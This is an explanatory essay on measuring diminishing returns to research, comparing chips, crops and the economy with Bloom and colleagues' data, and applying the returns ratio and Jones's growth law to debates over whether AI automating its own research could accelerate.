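# Testing for diminishing returns in AI and other technologies: how many doublings of output each doubling of input buys

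## The ratio and the claims it can test

Research on a technology usually gets harder as the technology improves, because engineers find the easy improvements early and later ones take more people, money and equipment. The returns ratio is one way to measure how much harder. It is the growth rate of output (the technology's performance) divided by the growth rate of input (the research effort), which gives the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input. If a crop's yield doubled while the research on it quadrupled, the ratio would be one half. Economists and AI researchers have calculated this ratio for computer chips, crops, medicines and AI software. They disagree about what the results mean for AI, which already does some of the research that improves it.

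Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained the comparison on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He spoke of "input-output curves" and used computing as his example because it has good data. From the early 1970s to the 2010s, the amount of computing a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the research effort behind that gain rose 18-fold. Shulman said some people conclude from the 18-fold rise that progress must eventually end. He thought they should compare that rise with the size of the gain.

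The comparison is easiest in doublings. Twenty doublings make slightly more than a million, so a million-fold rise is 19.9 doublings. Four doublings make 16, so an 18-fold rise is 4.2 doublings. The ratio is then

log₂(1,000,000) ÷ log₂(18) = 19.93 ÷ 4.17 = 4.8

Computing doubled almost five times for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of computing therefore took about 16% more researchers than the one before, and twenty such increases multiply the number of researchers by roughly 18.

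Patel offered a shortcut in the same conversation, which was to divide one growth rate by the other. Chip density grew 35% a year and the number of researchers grew 7% a year, so the ratio is 5. This works because the number of doublings in a period is the growth rate times the number of years, divided by 0.69, and the years and the 0.69 cancel in the ratio. The result is exact only in log points, meaning growth measured in natural logarithms, where a doubling is 0.69. A chip that doubles its transistors every two years grows by 0.35 log points a year, which is Patel's 35%, but its annual compound growth rate is 41%. Using compound rates for both chips and researchers would give nearly 6, because compounding raises the faster rate proportionally more.

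Both sets of figures come originally from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues counted transistors on a chip rather than operations per dollar, the measure Shulman named. A count that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 rises about three million-fold, so Shulman's figure of a million is round and somewhat low, and the full period gives a ratio of 5.2. Any ratio near 5 would be enough for his argument.

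Research input is the effort that goes into improving a technology. A plain headcount of researchers is one measure, but it leaves out spending on equipment and counts everyone equally, though the last person hired may be less able than the first. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. For AI, the input may be a mix of labour and computing power. Research productivity is the percentage improvement in a year divided by that year's research input. Chips improved at about the same pace throughout while research input rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its starting level.

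Each technology needs its own measure of output. For a whole economy or industry, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. TFP rises when output grows by more than extra workers and machines can explain. The essay *Draft for comment* describes Robert Solow's finding that American output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949, while capital per worker rose only about 30%. Solow attributed seven-eighths of the gain to technical improvement.

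Two measures matter for AI: compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times, or about once every nine months.

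### Three meanings of diminishing returns

An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity and a returns ratio of nearly 5 describe the same history. People who quote the fall tend to sound gloomy and people who quote the ratio tend to sound excited, and part of the trouble is that "diminishing returns" can mean any of these:

- Each further doubling of the output takes more research than the last.
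- A doubling of research yields less than one doubling of the output.
- Progress is close to a limit.

Chips became harder to improve. The industry needed 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period to keep up the pace it had at the start. The claim that each doubling takes more work than the last is a weak one, because it is true at any steady ratio, whether the work increases slowly or quickly. At a ratio of 10, the research input still has to grow by about 7% per doubling, and at a ratio of 1 it has to grow by 100%.

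Each doubling of chip research produced at least a doubling of chip performance. Otherwise, a million-fold gain in performance would have needed more than a million-fold rise in research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observed that the chipmaker Intel's spending on each new generation of processors had grown exponentially, but that computing power had doubled faster than the cost. A footnote credits Shulman with the remark that "Intel does not employ 343 million people."

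Some of the 4.8 doublings may have come from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, that the chip industry's research input doesn't include. The ratio can't separate these out, because it only compares how much input and output grew over the same years. But those discoveries would have to account for most of the doublings to bring the ratio below 1.

The chip figures cannot show whether progress is near a limit. A technology can improve at a steady rate until shortly before it meets a physical barrier, and its past growth would look the same if the barrier were decades away. Shulman accepted that such a barrier will eventually make further improvement in chips impossible. He also thought in 2023 that the ratio for chips had fallen somewhat as progress slowed, though by less than one might expect, because research input was growing more slowly too. Even a technology with a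 ratio of one half may be far from its limit and may keep improving as long as its budget keeps growing. *Draft for comment* argues similarly that ideas get harder to find across the economy as a whole, but that this alone does not imply stagnation.

Recent arguments about AI use all of these meanings, sometimes within one article. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace, partly because keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. But chip performance grew rapidly for four decades despite the same kind of rising difficulty. Naam's stronger argument is a separate estimate that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A measured ratio could support this estimate or count against it, because the estimate concerns how much progress a given amount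 of effort produces. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a third kind of claim. According to Stanford's long-running study of AI, scaling, the practice of improving models by making them bigger and training them with more compute, is hitting limits. A ratio from past years would not help much in judging this claim, which requires evidence about the limits themselves, such as how much electricity, capital or training data remains.

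### When the value 1 matters

For most technologies, a ratio of 1 is not a special threshold. Better corn varieties, for example, give farmers more bushels per acre, but a larger harvest doesn't increase the number of plant scientists developing the next variety. The ratio for corn is still useful because it shows how fast research has to grow to keep yields rising at a chosen pace. Research would have to grow a little faster at a ratio of 0.9 than at a ratio of 1.1.

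The ratio also depends on how one measures output. Suppose engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area. On a chip of fixed size, each doubling of the count along the edge means two doublings of the count over the area, so the same chips and researchers would give a ratio of 2.4 instead of 4.8. Both figures are correct, but it makes little sense to ask whether a ratio is above or below 1 when a different measure of output can change the answer.

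AI that can do the work of a researcher is different because its output has a natural unit, the amount of research it can perform. Shulman explained that if an AI worker can substitute for a human, doubling the number of computers allows two copies to run instead of one, and the copies can work on different problems. More efficient software has the same effect on a fixed stock of computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) accordingly treats the total amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by the AI's computational efficiency, so doubling either one doubles the research workforce. It then matters a great deal whether the next doubling needs more or less than twice the work, because the last doubling supplied twice the workforce.

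Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the system's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. The next doubling will take more than two papers because the easy ideas are gone, and how soon it comes depends on how many more it takes.

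| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Efficiency doublings per doubling of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 | 1 |
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 0.6 |

Every row has diminishing returns, meaning that each doubling takes more work than the last. The doublings take longer and longer only in the bottom row. In the top row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up even though the hardware stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a formal model in which each improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last, but growth still accelerates if returns exceed 1.

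Yudkowsky had posed the general problem in 2013 under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment": whether the process dies out or feeds on itself when a machine's intelligence goes into improving the machine. He compared it to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many neutrons each neutron goes on to produce. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, that number was 1.0006, which was enough for the reaction to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky did not think any single historical trend, including the one in chips, could answer the question, and he asked for models of the underlying causes. Shulman told Patel that he had made an early version of the input-output calculation at MIRI about ten years before their interview, mainly with data from Intel and other large chipmakers.

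Shulman's figures would put the chip industry far above the top row of the table. If computers had been doing the chip research all along, each doubling of their power would have doubled the workforce when only 16% more researchers were needed. He said this holds only if the output can serve as the input, and that anything research needs that AI cannot supply eventually becomes the bottleneck.

The chip industry of the past did not meet the condition. Its engineers used better computers every year, but people still did the research. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an earlier blog post on the same question, guessed that even a large change in the speed of Intel's computers would have moved the eighteen-month doubling time of its chips by only a month or so, because computing power was not the main limit on the engineers' progress. So the 4.8 comes from a period when human researchers were the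 input and chips were the output. Applying it to AI researchers requires assuming that chip research would get harder in the same way with a very different workforce, and that the factories and laboratories could keep up with that workforce.

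## What the ratio measures in theory

The ratio of 4.8 for chips is arithmetic on two historical records. Using it to work out how much research the next doubling will need takes a theory of how research turns into progress, and most writers on the subject use the same one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain productivity in a whole economy, and others have since applied it to single technologies. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the law of motion in essentially this form:

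growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, and S is the research input. The growth rate is in log points a year. The constant δ converts units and does not affect the ratio.

The duplication exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because some of them repeat each other's work, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

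The difficulty exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. For a given staff, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumed that β = 0, so improvement never gets harder. At β = 1 each doubling of A halves the growth rate, and at β = 3 it cuts the rate to an eighth. Chips have a low β. If λ is 1, research productivity is δ × A^(−β), so the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips during a million-fold improvement means that 1,000,000^β = 18, which makes β about 0.21.

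Many papers write the same law with φ = 1 − β, so that it gives the absolute amount of progress rather than the percentage:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

The two versions can give opposite impressions. At the end of the chip period, each researcher contributed an eighteenth of the percentage gain that one had at the start. But computing per dollar was by then a million times higher, so each researcher added about 55,000 times as much of it in absolute terms. Chip ideas therefore got harder to find only when progress is measured in percentages. For the American economy, Jones puts β at around 3, assuming λ = 1, and each researcher's contribution falls by either measure.

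### Steady growth and the ratio λ/β

To get from the law to the ratio, write gA for the growth rate of output and gS for the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum:

ln gA = ln δ + λ ln S − β ln A

Now consider how each side changes over time. The constant drops out, and the change in the logarithm of a quantity is its growth rate:

d(ln gA)/dt = λ gS − β gA

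Under steady growth gA is constant, so the left side is zero. That leaves λ gS = β gA, and therefore

gA ÷ gS = λ ÷ β

The research input grows just fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, a staff that grows 7% a year supports progress of 35% a year, which roughly matches the history of chips.

The ratio can't separate the two exponents. λ = 1 with β = 0.2 gives 5, and so does λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. More years of data don't help while growth stays steady, because output and input rise together and each year repeats the same information. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found an extreme case in American data, where TFP and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974 between 1948 and 2014. The 67 yearly figures gave only about as much information for telling λ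 from β as three independent ones would.

Economists therefore tend to assume a value for λ and work out β from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 3/4 for the whole economy, which lowers the estimate of β to 2.4. The estimate falls because crowding among researchers then explains part of the fall in research productivity. The ratio is 0.31, close to its value when λ = 1 and β is slightly above 3.

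The choice of λ makes no difference to the forecast if research input keeps growing at its old pace, but it matters a lot if the input jumps. A tenfold overnight increase in research staff would make progress ten times as fast at λ = 1 but only about three times as fast at λ = 0.5, even if the ratio had been the same in both cases for decades.

### Counting cumulative research

It is also possible to compare total research with total progress, which removes the need for steady growth. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^β gives

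A^(β−1) × dA/dt = δ × S^λ

The left side is the rate at which A^β ÷ β rises. Adding up both sides from year 0 to year T gives

A(T)^β − A(0)^β = βδ × (total of S^λ over those years)

So the increase in A^β is proportional to cumulative research, after discounting duplicated work. If λ is 1 and the technology has improved so much that A(0)^β is negligible, A is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative research then produces 1/β doublings of A, however unevenly the research was spread over the years.

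The formula also gives the research needed for each successive doubling of A. Moving A from 1 to 2 raises A^β by 2^β − 1, and moving it from 2 to 4 raises A^β by 2^β times as much, so each doubling needs 2^β times the research of the one before. That is twice as much at β = 1, and 16% more at β = 0.21, the value for chips.

In practice, the starting level can matter for a long time. At β = 0.2, the technology has to improve 32-fold before A^β doubles. A study that starts counting partway through a technology's history also leaves out earlier research, so cumulative input appears to grow faster than it did and the ratio looks too low.

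### Why 1 is the threshold when the output does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, and that the research input is proportional to the level of the technology, S = k × A. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes this assumption about AI software, while holding constant the compute available for experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, justify it for the case in which A measures how efficiently AI systems run. Substituting k × A for S in the law gives

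growth rate of A = δ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and everything depends on the sign of λ − β.

If λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. If the ratio equals 1, A cancels out of the right side and growth continues at a constant rate. If it is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ = 1 and β = 1.5, for example, each takes 41% longer, and in the long run A grows roughly as the square of time. The technology keeps improving in this case, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

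Papers that use φ express the same threshold as φ + λ > 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does this for the case in which AI labour can easily replace compute, the other input.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI software is improving ten times as fast after about 17 months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 19 months, by which time A would be infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that the law stops holding before then, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also expect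 the ratio to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical and computational limits.

The ratio decides whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents. Historical data can't separate the two exponents, so the pace remains uncertain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the staff more than doubles the pace of progress, which is odd because λ is supposed to account for duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. Keeping the ratio at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 gives β = 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17.

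A more basic doubt is whether progress can speed up without limit as the workforce grows, as the term S^λ allows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that in the conventional model, historical growth rates can be used to infer whether the feedback loop will explode. If there is a limit to how much work researchers can usefully do in parallel, the outcome also depends on another parameter. Past growth rates may contain little information about that parameter because, as Chan and colleagues note, economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve.

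### How the ratio misleads outside steady growth

The equality between the ratio and λ/β requires gA to be constant. When it isn't, rearranging the earlier equation shows the error:

gA ÷ gS = λ/β − [d(ln gA)/dt] ÷ (β × gS)

As long as the research input is growing, the measured ratio is too low while progress is speeding up and too high while it is slowing down.

Suppose a technology has λ = β = 1, so that the true value is 1, and its research input and performance have both grown 20% a year for a long time. Funders then become excited, and the research input starts growing 40% a year. At first, performance is still improving at 20% a year, so the ratio falls to 0.5 even though the difficulty of the research hasn't changed.

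| Years since the jump | Output growth per year | Ratio at that moment | Ratio over the whole time since the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 28% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The last column matters most in practice, because researchers usually have starting and final figures for each series and divide the total growth of one by that of the other. After ten years this method still gives 0.83. If the output could serve as its own research input, someone reading the table after five years would conclude that progress was bound to fade, when the technology is exactly on the threshold.

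The distortion lasts longer when β is smaller and when the technology grows more slowly. Jones calculates how long it lasts for an economy whose TFP is growing at 2% a year when its steady rate is 1%. Half of the gap closes in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2. If growth again starts at double the steady rate and β is 0.2, but the steady rate is 35%, as for chips, Jones's formula gives about six years for half of the gap to close.

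The ratio may settle even faster for AI, since the research staff of leading laboratories has been more than doubling every year. At that pace, with λ = 1, most of the error would disappear within about three years. But the available figures often cover different years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures the growth of research staff mostly since late 2022, but measures gains in the efficiency of running AI models from April 2024 to November 2025. The paper acknowledges that the ratio is therefore mismatched.

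The error is most extreme when the research staff stays constant. Suppose again that λ = β = 1, and that a team of fixed size improves a technology by 10% in its first year. The team adds the same absolute amount each year, so after ten years the technology has doubled and is improving at 5% a year, and after thirty years it has quadrupled and is improving at 2.5% a year. Returns are diminishing, but the ratio is infinite because its denominator, the growth in research input, is zero. If the team had shrunk a little each year, the ratio would be negative.

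Cumulative research gives the right answer here. An initial growth rate of 10% implies that the technology started with the equivalent of ten years of the team's work behind it. Ten more years double both the cumulative total and the technology's output, so the ratio is 1. Milder versions of the problem are common, because dividing growth rates gives a high ratio for any technology that improves quickly while its research effort grows slowly. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, this method gives 2.4, about three times the value that Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the whole law.

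### Choosing a unit: Felten's chess argument

Counting a chip's transistors over its whole area instead of along one edge squares the measure of output, which is why it doubles the ratio. In terms of the law, replacing A with B = A² leaves λ unchanged and halves β:

growth rate of B = 2δ × S^λ × B^(−β/2)

Changing the unit of output also changes the threshold, so it can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. If the research workforce is proportional to A, it is proportional to the square root of B, and growth accelerates only when the ratio for B exceeds 2. The threshold is 1 only when output is measured in a unit where doubling it doubles the research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for this by adding an exponent, η, for how strongly research input per unit of compute responds to the technology. The condition on efficiency becomes λη/β >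 1, and whether it holds doesn't depend on the unit of A.

Taking the logarithm of a measure distorts the ratio more than squaring it does. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, whose percentage growth falls every year, so the ratio drifts towards zero. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used a logarithmic scale to argue against an intelligence explosion in a January 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

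Felten's example was computer chess. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win 64% of the points in games between them. The ratings of the best programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while their computing capacity and the performance of their algorithms had grown exponentially. Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its ability as a designer. If intelligence then rises each year by an amount proportional to its own logarithm, it grows like T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line.

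Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating every rating gives a scale, which he called ExpElo, on which the same history is exponential. ExpElo predicts games from the ratio of two ratings and Elo from the difference, but the predictions are identical. He added that anyone can convert any measure this way, in either direction. He still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes evenly spaced 200 points apart.

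One reader, Sami Liedes, answered that games only rank players by strength, so any numerical rating is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but he thought other tasks had a natural unit, such as the error rate in image recognition. In his next post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considered an AI system whose error rate falls exponentially. Such a system adds no value until it makes fewer errors than people do. Most of its value arrives soon after that point, and the gains level off as errors approach zero. Even with a natural unit, then, the same progress follows a different curve depending on whether one plots the error rate, its logarithm or the value to users.

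It seems better to choose a unit that fits the question than to look for a natural one. Elo is the right scale for predicting who will win a match. For measuring how much computing a better program saves, it makes more sense to convert rating gains into the speedup that would have had the same effect. Erdil and colleagues do this for Stockfish, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of speed. At that rate, the 50 points a year that Felten reports for the best programs equal about one doubling every two years. Erdil and colleagues also give a rule for choosing among a measure, its logarithm and its exponential, which is to use the version that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does.

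The two scales also lead to different expectations. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would have a rating of about 3,600. Stockfish was already at about 3,400, so he expected ratings to flatten within a few years. Even then, programmers could keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given rating.

We can't answer Felten's question about self-improving machines on either scale without knowing how much research a better machine can do. His T log T result also assumes that research adds an absolute amount to intelligence, whereas in Jones's law research determines the percentage growth rate. If a machine's research output were the logarithm of A and ideas got no harder to find (β = 0), growth would be faster than exponential. With any β above zero, the rising difficulty of finding ideas would eventually outweigh the gain in research output, and the percentage growth rate would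 fall. Felten's pessimistic conclusion therefore also holds under Jones's law if β is above zero and research output grows only with the logarithm of A.

The analogy between chess and machine design is doubtful on this point, because a chess program uses extra computing to search more deeply in a single game, where each further step adds less. A laboratory can use it to run more AI researchers on different problems, and the only loss is from duplicated work. Felten himself wrote that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, though he found it very plausible.

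Measures of AI progress have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of the ratio for AI research measure algorithmic efficiency by training compute. The number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently models run, and it is unknown whether research has had similar returns in improving that efficiency. There is also no agreed way to convert an increase in a model's capability into an equivalent number of researchers.

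### Fitting the law to data

Dividing growth rates is the crudest of the methods that Erdil and colleagues compare. The others are attempts to estimate λ and β from fluctuations in the two series.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing growth rates | Average growth of output and input | Can be badly wrong outside steady growth |
| Linear regression | Frequent data, with output rising in every period | Fails when output stalls or falls |
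| Maximum likelihood | A long series and a good model of random shocks | Results shift with the kind of shock assumed |
| Bayesian inference | Initial beliefs about the parameters, and as little as one measured growth rate | Initial beliefs drive much of the result when data are scarce |

The law has three unknowns, δ, λ and β, so fitting it requires growth rates from at least three periods, and therefore four measurements of the technology. Allowing for random variation requires more measurements. Linear regression uses the law's logarithmic form, which relates the logarithm of the growth rate to the logarithms of A and S. But a negative growth rate has no logarithm, and American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use regression on it.

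Maximum likelihood estimation adds random shocks to the law, then searches for the exponents and shock size that make the recorded history most probable. Applied to American TFP from 1948 to 2014, it gave λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Both exponents are very uncertain, but their ratio, λ/β = 0.25, is close to the 0.27 that comes from dividing the growth rates.

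Even this agreement assumes that research raises productivity. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times to gauge its uncertainty, six runs produced a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress down. The standard error of the ratio was 17.4 with those runs included and 0.06 without them. A formal test could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it. A ratio of growth rates can't reveal this problem, because it can be calculated for any two growing series, even if they are unrelated.

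The estimates of λ, β and the ratio also depend substantially on how the random shocks are modelled, and theory gives little guidance about which model is right. Small random movements describe most of Stockfish's progress, but the program improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues had to allow for such jumps because a model with only small movements can give biased estimates.

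Bayesian inference is used when there is too little data for the methods above. It starts with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible before looking at the data, and adjusts it to fit the available data. The survey's prior for the ratio put 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 38. In each of four software fields, a single measured growth rate narrowed this to a range whose upper end was between 3 and 13 times its lower end.

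Some of this result comes from the prior rather than the single data point. Erdil and colleagues designed the prior so that exponential growth in both output and input was the typical case, which favours values near the simple ratio. They report that this choice had a significant effect. One data point also can't test whether the law itself holds, so the ranges don't account for the possibility that it doesn't.

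Longer series would reduce the error from random noise but wouldn't fix other problems, such as the delay before research affects a product. If the delay is five years, today's progress comes from the staff of five years ago. This doesn't distort the ratio when staff has grown steadily, because the growth rate was the same then, but if hiring has recently accelerated, dividing by current staff growth makes the ratio too low. Estimating the delay would add another unknown, and the series has barely enough data to estimate three.

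Progress also affects research input. A breakthrough may attract people to a field, which makes the data overstate how much extra researchers achieve. Or a company may hire more people because progress has slowed, which makes the data understate it. Economists usually deal with this by finding an outside event that changed the amount of research and could affect progress only through that change. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event for Stockfish and found nothing suitable.

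No estimation method can make up for a poor choice of input or output measure. For chess programs, the input could be the few people working on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow group often grows much faster. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because they didn't know how to count the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed. Output can be just as uncertain. China's TFP grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004 or hardly at all, depending on which GDP figures are used, which would put the returns ratio anywhere from substantial to near zero.

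Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions about AI are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. Experimenters who set the number of researchers or the amount of compute in advance know that success didn't determine that input. They can also vary one input while holding the other fixed, which never happened in the historical data.

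## Industry studies: chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Writers who compare returns to research across technologies mostly start from a study by Bloom and colleagues, which also supplied Shulman's chip figures. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, applied one method to chips, crops, medicines, deadly diseases, the American economy and company records.

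"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests whether a constant research effort can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate, as many growth models assume. In nearly every case, constant effort could not do so, because research productivity had fallen. The returns differed widely, however. In the paper's data, a doubling of research input produced about five doublings of transistor density but well under half a doubling of corn yields.

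### How the study measured output and input

For chips, the output is the number of transistors on a microprocessor. Bloom and colleagues set its growth at 35% a year for the whole period from 1971 to 2014, based on the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, rather than measuring it year by year. The input is research spending by Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and about thirty other companies, including firms that make chip-making equipment. Conglomerates such as Toshiba also research many other products, so the study counts their spending in proportion to the share of their patents that concern semiconductors.

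Here and elsewhere, the study converts research spending into a number of researchers using the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage.

Transistor counts leave out what a chip costs to make, so the second measure of chip progress is the semiconductor industry's TFP. The study compares TFP growth with research spending five years earlier, because research takes time to affect production.

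For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the output is the average American harvest per acre. Harvest per farmer rose faster, but partly because of tractors, and the study has no data on tractor research. One version of the input covers only research on better seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, and the other adds research on herbicides and pesticides. According to *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), figures for how companies divided seed research among the crops exist for only eight years between 1960 and 2001. There were no records of how private pesticide research was divided, so the study estimated it by averaging three related series.

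The study also covers American agriculture as a whole, comparing its TFP first with American and then with global farm research. For the whole economy, the output is TFP growth by decade since the 1930s. The input is investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which are mostly research and development but also include software, music, books and films.

### The ratios compared

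Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of output. For chip density this is 6.8% ÷ 35%, or 0.19. In the table λ is set to 1, so the returns ratio under steady growth is 1/β. The last column gives the direct ratio of average growth rates. The β values for agriculture and semiconductor TFP are derived from the study's published growth rates and appendix, and rounding could shift the crop values by 0.1 or 0.2.

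| Output and research input | Years | β | 1/β | Direct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, chip research | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Semiconductor TFP, chip research | 1975–2011 | 0.3–0.4 | 2.3–3.2 | – |
| Farm TFP, American research | 1970–2007 | 2.2 | 0.45 | – |
| Farm TFP, global research | 1980–2010 | 3.3 | 0.30 | – |
| Corn yield, seed research | 1969–2009 | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
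| Corn yield, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Soybean yield, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Soybean yield, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cotton yield, seed research | 1969–2009 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Cotton yield, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Wheat yield, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
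| Wheat yield, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| American TFP, American research | 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Some figures in the drafts differ from those in the published article. In slides from 2018, for example, Bloom and colleagues gave 3.4 for the economy.

Chips are the only technology here with a ratio clearly above 1. Part of their lead comes from measuring output by transistor density, since nobody has shown that doubling transistors is worth as much as doubling corn. TFP allows a fairer comparison because it means the same thing in every industry. Semiconductor TFP grew roughly 15% a year, less than half as fast as density, so its ratio is lower. But its β of 0.3 to 0.4 is still far below the 2.2 to 3.3 for farming and the 3.1 for the economy, so the choice of unit explains only part of the difference.

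The crop exponents are estimated from much less progress than the chip exponent. Chip density doubled more than twenty times during the study, while corn yields less than doubled. It therefore seems safer to read corn's β of 7.2 as a description of four decades in which seed research grew 23-fold and yields grew by about three-quarters. If the exponent also held for future progress, the next doubling of corn yields would need about 150 times as much research as the last one.

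The estimate of β also depends heavily on which research is counted. For corn, adding crop protection research lowers β from 7.2 to 4.5, because that research grew more slowly. For agriculture as a whole, replacing American research with global research raises β from 2.2 to 3.3. Plant breeding in the United States and abroad benefits farmers in both places, so neither the American nor the global count is obviously right.

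Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, shows that an Iowa corn plant produced about as much corn in 2020 as in 1963. Yields per acre more than doubled because farmers now put more than twice as many plants on each acre. Transistor gains also came from tighter packing, but doubling corn yields took far more research than doubling the number of transistors on a chip.

### Why chip research productivity fell so fast

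Bloom and colleagues find that semiconductors have the least diminishing returns of all their cases, even though research productivity fell faster for chips (6.8% a year) than for the whole economy (5.1% a year). They attribute the faster fall to how quickly the industry expanded its research.

Chip density grew at a constant rate, so research productivity in chips had to fall exactly as fast as research input rose. The 6.8% for chips is therefore the growth rate of research input, and an industry that had added researchers more slowly would have shown a smaller fall.

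If chip research had grown 4.3% a year, the rate for the whole economy, and β were 0.19, chip density would have settled at about 22% growth a year, doubling roughly every three years instead of every two. If research in the whole economy had instead grown at the chip industry's 6.8%, steady TFP growth would have been only about 2.2% a year. Extra research produced much more progress in chips, measured in transistors, than in the whole economy, even though the measured productivity of chip research was falling faster.

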